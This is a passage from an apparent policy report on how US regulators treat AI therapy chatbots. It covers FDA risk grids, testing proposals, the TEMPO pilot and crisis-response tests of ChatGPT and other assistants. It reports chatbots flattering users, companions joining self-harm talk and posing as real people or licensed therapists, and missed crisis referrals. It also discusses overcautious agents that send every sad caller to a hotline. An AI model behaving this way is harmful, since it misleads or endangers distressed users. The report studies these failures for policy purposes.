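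The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although both only provide information. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both operate autonomously.

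The FDA would judge an output by what it does, not how the company labels it, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer would not make it less directive. A function for patients may rank higher than the same function for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The agency would also look at whole conversations, since a chat can start by giving information and later give instructions.

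Consider a voice agent that phones people with depression and leads them through CBT while a clinician oversees the treatment. None of the examples above involves psychotherapy, so its place on the grid is a matter of judgement, and different parts of one call would land in different places:

| What the agent does | How independently it acts | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how avoidance keeps anxiety going | Information only | Limited |
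| Tells the patient to face a feared situation this week | Directs an action | Moderate; the patient may get worse or give up |
| Moves the patient on to a new stage of treatment | Acts under supervision, if the clinician approves the change | Moderate to severe |
| Hears "I can't see the point any more" and continues the lesson | Acts by itself, if nobody else is listening | Severe |

Under the last row, the agent is a high-risk product regardless of what else the call contains. Human oversight lowers the risk only if it comes in time. A clinician who reads the transcript the next morning can change next week's exercise but can't take back a reply already sent. The axis also fits psychotherapy poorly because it separates giving information from taking action, even though the conversation itself is the treatment.

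An agent could also be too cautious and send every sad caller to a crisis line. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA would count this as a fault because it can cause unnecessary care and anxiety and reduce trust in the tool.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain how much evidence each region of the grid requires or how the regions correspond to the three legal device classes. The FDA also does not explain which functions count as devices, so a company that sells its voice agent as a way to relax could still argue that the agent falls outside the grid.

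### Examining software like a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering an approach it calls competency assessment for devices whose conversations nobody can list in advance. It would assess them the way a medical school assesses students, who cannot be tested on every patient they will meet. The school tests their knowledge and judgement on a sample of cases, supervises them in practice and checks on them later.

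Evaluation would begin with benchmarking, in which the company must run many test cases through the finished product, not just the underlying LLM. The paper lists ten abilities to test. Three concern safety: recognizing emergencies, staying within the product's purpose even when a user tries to manipulate it, and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including asking the right follow-up questions. The others are consistency, equal performance across groups of patients, and safe behaviour by systems that plan and carry out tasks.

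Benchmarks can test exactly the situations that trials avoid. No ethics board would let researchers put hundreds of suicidal people in the hands of an untested chatbot, but a company can invent them. If its voice agent handled 300 invented crises without missing one, the company could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of similar cases, since

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

That holds only for similar cases. Real callers may be much vaguer than invented ones.

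The paper describes five methods for the next step, clinical confirmation. A company could run the device on records of real patients, run it alongside real care with its outputs hidden, test it on actors who play patients, have clinicians judge its handling of real cases, or conduct a prospective study, which might be a randomized trial. The FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also covers the proposal.

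Some of these methods work better for a device that reads scans than for one that talks. In a hidden test, the patient never hears the agent's replies, so the conversation can't develop and the test shows only how the agent would have answered each remark. Using actors to play patients, as medical training already does, is a better choice.

But an actor has no depression to recover from. The first four methods can show that a tool behaves like a competent therapist, which is also what Limbic's blinded comparison of sessions measured, whereas only a prospective study with a control group can show that it makes patients better. The FDA concedes that some of these designs may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way. If a tool's maker claims it treats depression, I would use the first four methods to prepare for a randomized trial, not replace it.

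Pamela Scott of the FDA told the advisers that the existing special controls for digital therapies include well-controlled clinical trials. Covington does not expect the agency to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

### More monitoring in return for less certainty

In its most consequential proposal, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors the device more closely once it is on the market. The company might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance.

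Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, is enthusiastic about monitoring products after launch. It argues that a trial before launch tests one version of a product in one group of people, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before its first sale. It says monitoring covers later versions and failures that nobody predicted.

This is a fair description of what trials miss, but reviewing samples is hard when errors are rare. Staff in the Therabot trial had to correct roughly one message in 2,000. If an update doubled that rate, clinicians would have to read about 47,000 replies from before the update and 47,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance threshold. At ten seconds per reply, each batch would take 130 hours. Reviewers could do better by focusing on conversations that software flags as risky, but they would miss whatever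 the software missed. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of the work.

Many companies also rent their foundation model from another company, which may update it without asking. A company could require notice of updates in its contract, or keep using a fixed version. It could also submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), the briefing for the advisers' meeting, suggests that such plans may be particularly useful for generative AI.

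The paper also proposes voluntary master files for foundation models. A model's developer would give the FDA confidential information, such as the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and how the developer announces updates. With the developer's permission, a therapy company could refer to the file in its own FDA application without seeing the contents. Having a file would not mean the FDA had approved the model for any use, and the therapy company would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

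The FDA admits that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Therapy companies are small customers for companies like OpenAI or Google. A developer might still cooperate if hospitals and device makers began choosing models based partly on disclosure, which Innolitics expects could happen.

### What companies, doctors and lawyers replied

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. The Chamber fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around the categories instead of the risks. The history of wellness claims suggests this fear is justified.

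The Chamber also opposes treating functions as riskier merely because patients use them. That argument works for its example, a tool that collects information for a later visit to a doctor, but not for a therapy call, where no professional reviews the agent's words before the patient hears them. The Chamber dislikes the term "competency" too, because it could suggest that a system has general, humanlike ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks.

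Healthcare providers were more concerned about blame. They want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The advisers had discussed the same problem in 2025. Jacobson thought developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said responsibility now usually falls on whoever deploys the tool. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that authorization might make matters worse because companies could use it as a defense when injured patients sued.

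The FDA has expressly left open whether it has the legal power to carry out these proposals. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit within existing law but those for monitoring may need new powers. Current quality rules require a company to retest a device after changing its design, but an LLM product's performance can drift without any deliberate change. The agency does have a starting point, because special controls can already include surveillance after sale. Lenz also notes that the FDA has previously offered to accept later evidence in place of early evidence but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

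Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The FDA regulates medical products, while the states license the people who practise medicine. An examination modelled on medical training comes close to the states' role. The FDA could reply that it would still be judging a product for a stated use, and this would be easier to argue if it focused on specific tasks, as the Chamber prefers.

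Even if the law allows the FDA to accept less evidence before a sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, companies may resist the monitoring. When the FDA asked earlier how to monitor medical AI in real use, patients called for stronger reporting and device companies opposed new requirements, according to Healthcare Dive. If companies got the lower requirements before a sale without the added monitoring, the FDA would have less evidence overall.

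### How the TEMPO pilot works

While it consults on that trade, the FDA is already testing a version of it in a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). The pilot depends on ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that makes recurring payments to healthcare organizations for managing chronic conditions and rewards them when patients improve. One of the pilot's four clinical areas is behavioural health, which here means depression or anxiety.

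FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out who may apply. The company must be based in the United States and have a finished device that the FDA has not yet authorized for the use in question. Patients must use the device alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, and it must not present a potential for serious risk. The untested worry app would fail because it has no clinician. The process then runs as follows:

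1. The company sends a statement of interest that names its device, the condition and the legal requirements it wants the FDA not to enforce.
2. The FDA asks selected applicants for safety data, reasons to expect a benefit, a plan for collecting data from real use, numerical goals for patients' outcomes and a date for seeking authorization.
3. The agency and the company agree on which requirements the FDA will leave unenforced. These can include premarket authorization, the rules for testing unauthorized devices on people, and even the rules on informed consent and ethics boards.
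4. The company offers the device to organizations in ACCESS, or uses it as a participant itself. It reports harms, new risks and progress to the FDA, perhaps every six months.
5. The company applies for ordinary authorization, using the data it has collected.

The exemption covers only care that the FDA expects ACCESS to pay for, so a company cannot use it to sell the same treatment to the general public. The FDA started taking statements in January 2026 and expects to choose up to about ten companies in each clinical area. Medicare's billing codes for digital treatments require authorization, so TEMPO gives unauthorized products a new way to reach Medicare patients.

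MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has picked two behavioural health companies. One of them, Limbic, offers Unpacked, in which an AI voice agent delivers CBT by telephone to English-speaking patients with anxiety or depression. A clinician oversees the treatment. Limbic's head office is in London, but the FDA counts a company as American if it has a US legal entity and tax number and keeps its device records at a registered US facility. Chief executive Ross Harper said the service would help with the shortage of mental health professionals. Limbic's trial against CBT workbooks tested an app, so it is only indirect evidence for Unpacked.

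SonderMind, a Denver company, plans to offer a smartphone app for adults with anxiety or depression to use alongside therapy or medication. It is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. MedTech Dive does not describe the app as a chatbot, so Limbic's service is a clearer test of how the FDA treats AI that conducts therapy.

These exclusions help explain how treatments for depression can meet the condition about serious risk. But they don't eliminate the risk, because a patient who has no suicidal thoughts at enrolment may have them a month later, and may tell the agent before anyone else.

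### Learning from patients before there is proof

One argument for the TEMPO pilot is that many people who can't find a therapist already confide in chatbots that nobody monitors. In the pilot, they would have a clinician, and the company behind the chatbot would have to look for harms and report them. If several thousand ACCESS patients take part, the pilot could also reveal harms too rare for trials to find. Compared with the FDA's pandemic exemption, the pilot is small and has a planned end.

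Critics reply that a shortage of care does not justify unproven care. In *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, Zuckerman acknowledged that many people go without therapy, "but that does not mean that anything is better than nothing." Abrams complained that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later, and said that companies should deal with drift before a product goes on sale. Both spoke about generative AI devices in general, before the pilot began, but their objections also apply to the pilot. The possible waiver of informed consent rules makes these objections more serious because, although clinicians must still explain a treatment to their patients, patients might not get the formal protections that clinical trial participants have.

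The pilot seems defensible to me on safety, as long as clinicians actually follow each patient closely. It is weaker on benefit, because the FDA asks for numerical goals but does not mention a control group. Many people with depression improve without treatment, as people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial did, so a TEMPO company could reach a respectable goal with a product that does nothing. ACCESS might also pay that company, if Medicare measures improvement from each patient's starting score.

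The FDA could test devices in TEMPO inexpensively through stepped-wedge trials, which Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, described to the advisers. In such a trial, every clinic eventually gets the product, but the starting times are chosen at random, so the clinics still waiting act as controls. A company that joins TEMPO already has to introduce its device gradually. If the FDA required a random order, it could learn whether the device helps without permanently denying it to anyone.

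### No authorized chatbot and no guidance

GAO found in November that no mental health chatbot had FDA authorization, which is consistent with the FDA's own list of AI devices. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), written for a company that sells a mental health app, reports that none of the 1,614 devices on that list in September was a generative AI product for mental health.

Whether the FDA has authorized generative AI for any other medical purpose depends on the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no apparent case, but Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says an LLM handles UpDoc's conversation with the patient while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions. A therapy company could not easily separate the two, because most medical decisions in therapy are about what to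 say next.

Some companies advertise a Breakthrough designation, which is easy to mistake for approval. The FDA gives this status to devices, usually still in development, that could more effectively treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. A device must also meet one of several other criteria, such as having no approved alternative. Its maker gets more contact with reviewers and priority review of its application. The designation does not permit the maker to sell the device, and it is not evidence that the device works, because the FDA requires only a reasonable expectation that it could. Woebot's designation, for example, never led to authorization.

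The FDA has also not published guidance on the evidence it wants for LLM therapy tools. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the discussion paper would inform future guidance, but didn't give a date. Covington warns that the guidance could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan two years later, and the main guidance documents years after that. In the meantime, the agency made policy through its decisions on individual products.

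If the FDA granted a De Novo request for an LLM therapist that works without a clinician, the special controls in that one decision would determine what every later company had to prove.

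## Why general-purpose chatbots fall outside medical device rules

Any special controls for an LLM therapist would apply only to companies that present a chatbot as a treatment. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not present ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that way, although millions of people use these assistants for emotional support.

### How many people use chatbots for support

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) gives the best figure for young Americans. RAND, a research organization, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, and 19.2% said they had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationwide. Almost the same share (19.8%) had received counselling from a professional. GAO's "nearly one-fifth" appears to be the same figure as RAND's 19.2%. A year earlier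 the share was 13.1%, which is the "one in eight" in the title of Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025).

About 43% of these users asked for such advice at least monthly, and 63% had told nobody about it. Although 92% found it somewhat or very helpful, the researchers warn that chatbots tend to flatter people, which could explain some of the approval. Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) notes that the survey did not separate therapy chatbots from general-purpose ones.

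Estimates of how much adults use chatbots for mental health depend on what researchers count. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, cites a 2025 study in which 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults had used LLMs for mental health purposes. The psychiatrist John Torous told the National Academy of Medicine that the figure is one in three people if emotional support is defined broadly. According to PHTI, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, only 3% of conversations with Claude involve therapy or emotional support. These figures can all be correct, because a person who seeks emotional support once and uses a chatbot for other tasks a hundred times still counts as a user in a survey but adds little to the share of conversations.

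OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap somewhat. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first group at 1.2 million people and the second at 560,000. By September 2026, OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, about 1.5 million people now show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT each week, roughly as many as ever used Woebot.

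These are rough estimates of rare events. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would raise 800,000 false alarms among 800 million people. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch real cases. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any population that large includes many people in crisis.

### The ways out of device law

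The simplest way for a company to avoid medical device rules is to make no medical claim, but the FDA does not treat the absence of a claim as decisive. When it revised its rule on intended use in the Federal Register (2021), it rejected the argument that only promotional claims count, because companies could then escape regulation by leaving the claims out. It cited people who sold synthetic marijuana labelled as incense, and others who sold balloons of nitrous oxide in the parking lot at a rock concert, where buyers knew what the gas was for without a label.

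The FDA added that claims matter most for a product with no therapeutic effect, such as honey. A product that affects the body can come under the FDA's authority without any claim. Good trial results, such as the lower scores on one depression questionnaire among ChatGPT users in the ChatMind trial, therefore make it harder for chatbot companies to argue that their products have no medical function.

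Companies can also disclaim medical use. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services for tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Courts have given such statements little weight when the facts contradict them. A label reading "not for drug use" did not protect sellers of imitation cocaine, and in the WHOOP case the FDA took customers' behaviour as evidence that the company's disclaimers had failed. A policy would count for more if the company trained its model to refuse such requests, but then a distressed user might get no help.

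The companies' best legal argument is that their products are general-purpose. EU law expressly excludes general-purpose software from the device definition. US law has no such express exclusion, but its intended-use test can produce the same result, as in the FDA's example of an app that operates a light for general use. A chatbot that drafts emails and corrects computer code looks similarly general-purpose. In the drug cases, people bought the product for its concealed use, whereas ChatGPT would keep most of its customers if nobody confided in it. But the FDA judges software function by function, so being general-purpose would not necessarily protect every function of a product from regulation.

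The last reason a chatbot may fall outside the rules concerns what its maker knows. Under a 2021 rule, the FDA will not infer a new intended use solely because a firm knows that health care providers prescribe or use its device in an unapproved way. This is much narrower than the short version of the rule, which is that a firm's knowledge of a use does not by itself make it an intended use. An older version, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, required a manufacturer to act if it merely knew that people would use its device for a purpose other than the one it was offered for. Manufacturers worried that this made them responsible whenever doctors used a device in an unapproved way. The FDA removed that sentence in 2021, after a first attempt in 2017 never took effect.

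That protection applies only when health care providers use devices that the FDA has already authorized or exempted from premarket notification. It doesn't cover ChatGPT, which is neither authorized nor exempted, or use by consumers, such as a teenager asking about panic attacks. The same regulation still allows the FDA to infer intent when a product is, with the company's knowledge, "offered or used for a purpose for which it is neither labeled nor advertised". OpenAI's published estimates would be good evidence of that knowledge.

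Knowledge is only one piece of evidence, however, and the FDA would have to convince a court that all the circumstances together show a medical purpose. So no clear exemption keeps general-purpose chatbots outside device law in the United States. They stay outside because the companies have a respectable argument and the FDA has not chosen to test it. (The agency's advisers set broadly available tools aside at their 2025 meeting.)

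### The eight-week course from a chatbot

Suppose a person tells a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor has diagnosed them with generalized anxiety disorder, and asks for an eight-week course of cognitive behavioural exercises to treat it. The chatbot can write much the same course as the one in the worry app, and it can adjust each week's exercises to what the user reports, which the app cannot do.

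| Who supplies the course | Who names the disorder | Likely status in the US | Evidence of benefit required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry app listed as a treatment | The company | Regulated device | Clinical data |
| Worry app that promises "calmer days" | Nobody | Wellness product | None |
| LLM therapy tool sold for anxiety disorder | The company | Regulated device | Clinical data |
| General-purpose chatbot, on request | The user | Not regulated as a device | None |

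The words that would make the worry app a regulated device also appear in the chatbot conversation, but the customer typed them. The chatbot might even reply that its course treats generalized anxiety disorder. The regulation counts statements by the company "or their representatives" as evidence of intent, but does not address whether model-generated text qualifies.

It makes some sense to treat the app and the chatbot differently. The app's maker chose the exercises, decided to sell them for a purpose and could have tested them. The chatbot's maker didn't choose the exercises or the purpose, and each person who asks gets a slightly different course, so there is no fixed treatment to test in a trial. But users of either product face the same exercises and the same chance of doing them badly, and neither company has to find out whether picturing a feared event makes their anxiety worse.

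### What chatbots write to people in crisis

The largest published tests come from OpenAI. In October 2025 the company updated GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, with help from more than 170 clinicians. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the updated model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o, and an automated grader scored the update against the version of GPT-5 released that August. All the test conversations were deliberately difficult.

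| Subject | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% (677 replies) | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | 50% | 97% |

In one sample conversation, a user believes that aircraft are stealing and inserting thoughts. The updated model's reply acknowledges the fear, denies that any aircraft can do this, and suggests grounding exercises and people to contact. This is an improvement over a chatbot that affirms the belief.

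The automated scores are better than the clinicians' ratings but deserve less trust, because OpenAI wrote the definition of a good reply, trained the model towards it and built the grader. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 92% mostly measures how well the model follows OpenAI's definitions. By the clinicians' count, the model still gave about three undesired replies about psychosis and mania for every five from GPT-4o. Since OpenAI picked hard cases, none of these figures measures how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

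Outside testers found more uneven results. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children, worked with a Stanford laboratory to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of support for teenagers. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) reported progress in how the chatbots responded to explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. But all four missed signs of hallucinations, paranoid thinking, mania and disordered eating, according to its report *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. The scripted chatbots that Martinengo and colleagues tested in 2019 had a similar weakness.

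Common Sense Media separately tested Meta AI's companions that August and found that they joined in discussions of self-harm and pretended to be real people.

Companies have since replaced the models in all these tests, so the failure rates of GPT-4o and the August GPT-5 are now mainly of historical interest. But a newer test shows that ChatGPT still misses warning signs. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes more than 4,000 prompts that testers sent before and after OpenAI launched a set of protections for teenagers on August 18, 2026. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made.

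Common Sense Media found that some results were worse with the new protections than before. The protections might not be the cause, because it tested in two periods and OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between them.

The testers also examined the alerts that OpenAI promises to send parents in high-risk situations. They set up more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and played four teenagers in crisis for up to an hour. In one script, a 14-year-old asks repeatedly for a plan to end her life. No parent got an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that some of the test accounts had not been linked that long. This weakens the finding considerably. If only six accounts had been linked for long enough, six failures would still be compatible with a system that sends alerts in up to 39% of such cases,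 since 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05.

Results from accounts that testers used for weeks are harder to dismiss. On one account, 541 prompts before the launch warranted a crisis resource, and the parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. On another account, 251 prompts after the launch warranted a crisis resource, and the parent again received two alerts, both within the hour. Common Sense Media reports that when its testers made similar disclosures to mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes. Fast alerts are evidently possible, although a service with a billion users would find them much harder to staff.

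### Whether chatbots already act as devices

Critics argue that regulators should look at what chatbots do. In *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), Gilbert, Harvey and colleagues argued that device law already covers chatbots used in patient care, and that these chatbots are too unreliable to win approval. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether two popular LLMs could be induced to give the kind of clinical decision support that the FDA regulates, and found that both readily did.

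Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to therapy, proposing that LLMs with therapy-like functions be regulated as medical devices. Duffourc, Verhees and Gilbert (2025) made the related argument that *AI characters are dangerous without legal guardrails*. In its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Data & Society concludes from its own research that LLMs regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them. It adds that users come to depend on them in ways that look very different from their use of traditional digital health devices.

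This is a convincing description of how people use chatbots, but it goes too far as a reading of current law. A product can produce device-like output without being intended as a device, as when a spreadsheet calculates an insulin dose. Output is evidence of what a product is intended for, and it may be a good reason to change the law, but it does not replace the intended-use test that Congress wrote.

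The first objection to regulating chatbots as devices concerns free speech. In the United States, an author can publish eight weeks of exercises for generalized anxiety disorder without asking the FDA. Critics also raised free speech against the 2021 rule, and the FDA answered that it uses a company's promotional speech only as evidence of what a product is for. It also relied on court decisions that give advertising less protection than other speech. Neither answer fully covers a chatbot, because the FDA would be regulating the reply itself, which is not an advertisement. The FDA could respond that software that assesses a person and adapts a treatment does more than a book. This distinction is reasonable, but the cases the FDA cited in 2021 do not establish it.

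A second difficulty is feasibility. A company seeking authorization normally names a condition and a group of patients, but a general-purpose chatbot can discuss any condition with any user. Companies can already identify some of the relevant conversations, however, and OpenAI reroutes sensitive ones to safer models. A regulator could therefore set requirements for that part of the service and leave out unrelated uses, such as help with spreadsheets. It would have to accept that the software that identifies sensitive conversations will miss some.

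Ambrose (2026) discusses state bills rather than device law in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, and argues that age checks and blanket bans would repeat mistakes from the regulation of social media and cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose favours parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The 2026 tests suggest that parental controls are a weak substitute for rules unless somebody checks that they work.

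Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, took a similar position in January 2026, saying that software "simply providing information" needed no FDA regulation. That description fits a chatbot that explains panic attacks, but it fits much less well when a chatbot tells someone with panic disorder which feared situation to face one day and changes the plan the next. By the reasoning in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, such a reply directs an action even if it ends with "talk to your doctor." But as Hall Render points out, the paper is relevant only to functions that already meet the definition of a device.

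The most serious objection is that people would lose help they cannot get elsewhere. PHTI concedes that free chatbots are not ideal for mental health but says "they are what people have access to". The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory reviewed all 116 comments sent to the FDA after its 2025 meeting. Its review, *Paranoid Android*, reports that a number of commenters also thought AI tools could improve access in underserved areas if they had adequate safeguards, but that clinicians generally opposed using them in place of professionals.

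RAND found that young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to ask a chatbot for advice, so many users probably have some access to care and are not using chatbots as a last resort. They would lose less if a chatbot refused to discuss treatment than users without other care, for whom the loss might be large. No trial has measured what happens to people when a chatbot they rely on starts refusing.

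### Therapist characters, health versions and talk of support

Some chatbots come much closer to being medical devices than a plain assistant does. Researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong told the FDA's advisers that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. A character that introduces itself as an anxiety therapist and offers treatment makes the kind of claim that would turn the worry app into a device.

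Who would be responsible is less clear, because ordinary users create the characters on some services. Under the intended-use regulation, a distributor or seller who intends a product for a new use must label it for that use. Read literally, this could make the person who wrote the therapist character responsible, but not the company that runs the service. The FDA could reply that a company that hosts, recommends and profits from the character is also offering it for that purpose. This case would be stronger than one against ChatGPT as a whole, because users see the character's medical purpose before they type anything.

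The comparison with general lighting does not work for health-branded chatbots, because the company has built and named a function for health. OpenAI, for example, announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space where people can connect their medical records, and said that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The company can still argue that the function only provides information. But Hall Render advises companies to consider realistic outputs and interactions with users, as well as their own statements, when they assess whether a function is a device. A disclaimer would seem weak if someone uploaded a psychiatric record and got a treatment plan.

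Marketing that mentions support is the weakest of these cases. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that ChatGPT "can provide a supportive space for people to process what they're feeling". One of the screens that introduce teenagers to ChatGPT is headed "Support your wellbeing". Neither statement names a disorder, and both resemble claims the FDA allows for wellness apps.

A company's safety work could be used as evidence that its chatbot is a medical device. Under the regulation, a product's design is evidence of its purpose, and OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies to people with delusions and suicidal thoughts. A regulator could call this designing a mental health tool. It would be bad if that risk led companies to do less safety work. The FDA could prevent this by stating in guidance that it will not treat crisis safeguards, on their own, as evidence of medical intent, much as it already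 does for certain communications about approved products.

### Proposals for closing the gap

One way to close the gap would be to regulate products by foreseeable use, a standard that already matters in product liability law. Emotional support is clearly a foreseeable use of ChatGPT. But the standard would also cover search engines and blank notebooks unless the law set a threshold, and any threshold would be hard to set well. One based on the percentage of people who use a product for emotional support would exempt the largest services, where 0.15% of users is more than a million people. Counting those users instead would bring in almost every popular product. Companies would also have a reason not to measure this use. OpenAI could publish its estimates partly because they had no automatic legal consequences.

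The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers to regulate chatbots by what they do. In April 2026, it wrote to lawmakers asking Congress to close the loophole for companies that say their products are not for medical use, according to the Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*. The AMA's *AI chatbots and mental health* also recommends barring chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions and from posing as licensed clinicians.

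A function test is attractive because it would treat the worry app and the chatbot alike. Regulators could apply it by sending a chatbot standard requests, such as the one for an eight-week course, and checking the responses. But they would still have to decide when information becomes treatment, and a single conversation could move between the two several times. A company might also respond by making its chatbot refuse anything that sounds clinical. The test is therefore better suited to therapist characters and health-branded features, which their makers have already separated from other functions, than to a whole assistant.

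The remaining option is to put duties on the underlying model and its developer, regardless of the model's intended use. A law could require large developers to test how their models reply to suicidal and delusional users, publish the results and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act contains similar duties for the most powerful models. Two speakers from MIT urged the FDA to require an interface through which independent researchers could test mental health tools with simulated crises, and the same idea would work for general-purpose models. It would remove the main weakness of OpenAI's 2025 results, which is that the company designed and scored its own tests.

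Testing the model alone, however, would miss features and behavior that depend on the rest of the product. ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, instructions and classifiers rather than a separate model, so a test of the bare model could not have shown whether parents receive alerts. GAO notes that there is no universal way to turn off chatbots' tendency to agree with users, because it depends on reward signals during training, the company's instructions to the model and users' own settings. The duties should therefore apply to the product as people use it, and the tests should be repeated after major updates.

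Such duties look like the most workable approach for general-purpose chatbots because they don't require proof of intent and they focus on failures that testers have found. They would not establish whether these chatbots help people over months or years. The Congressional Research Service observes that most of what is known comes from short-term studies or company disclosures, and suggests that Congress consider funding longer studies. Congress would have to create the duties or leave them to the states, because the FDA has no power over software that is not a device.

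## Consumer protection cases, state laws and lawsuits

Several states have imposed duties on chatbot companies. Consumer protection agencies and injured users can also act against products that are not medical devices, without having to prove that the maker intended them as treatments. Most of these checks work only after people have begun using the product.

| Check | Trigger | What must be proved | Remedy | Time from launch to action |
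|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer protection law | A misleading claim, broken promise or unfair practice | For a health claim, that the company lacked adequate evidence | Orders, refunds, sometimes penalties | Lumosity 9 years, BetterHelp 10, Cerebral 4 |
| European data protection law | Use of personal data | No legal basis, or missing safeguards | Suspension, fines | Replika, 5 years |
| State AI therapy laws | An offer of therapy, or a claim to provide it | That the company made the offer or claim | Fines, in some states private suits | None, once the law is in force |
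| Licensing law | Practising, or claiming a licence, without one | The claim or the practice, but no injury | Court order to stop | Character.AI, nearly 4 years |
| Product liability | An injury or death | A defect or carelessness that caused it | Damages | Character.AI 2 years, ChatGPT under 3 |

### Three cases from the app years

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Before making an objective claim, a company must have a reasonable basis for it, and for health benefits the FTC expects competent and reliable scientific evidence. This rule applies whether or not the product is a medical device. The FTC could therefore act against the worry app's maker for promising "Calmer days in eight weeks", even though the FDA would not. The FTC would need to show only that the company lacked adequate evidence that the exercises work, not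 that they fail.

In January 2016 the FTC used this rule against Lumos Labs. The company had advertised its Lumosity games as a way to do better at work and school, delay memory decline and reduce the effects of conditions including post-traumatic stress and ADHD. It agreed to pay $2 million of a $50 million judgment, with the rest suspended because of its finances. The order required the company to have scientific evidence for similar claims in future and to give subscribers an easy way to cancel. Nine years later, the company received FDA clearance for Prismira.

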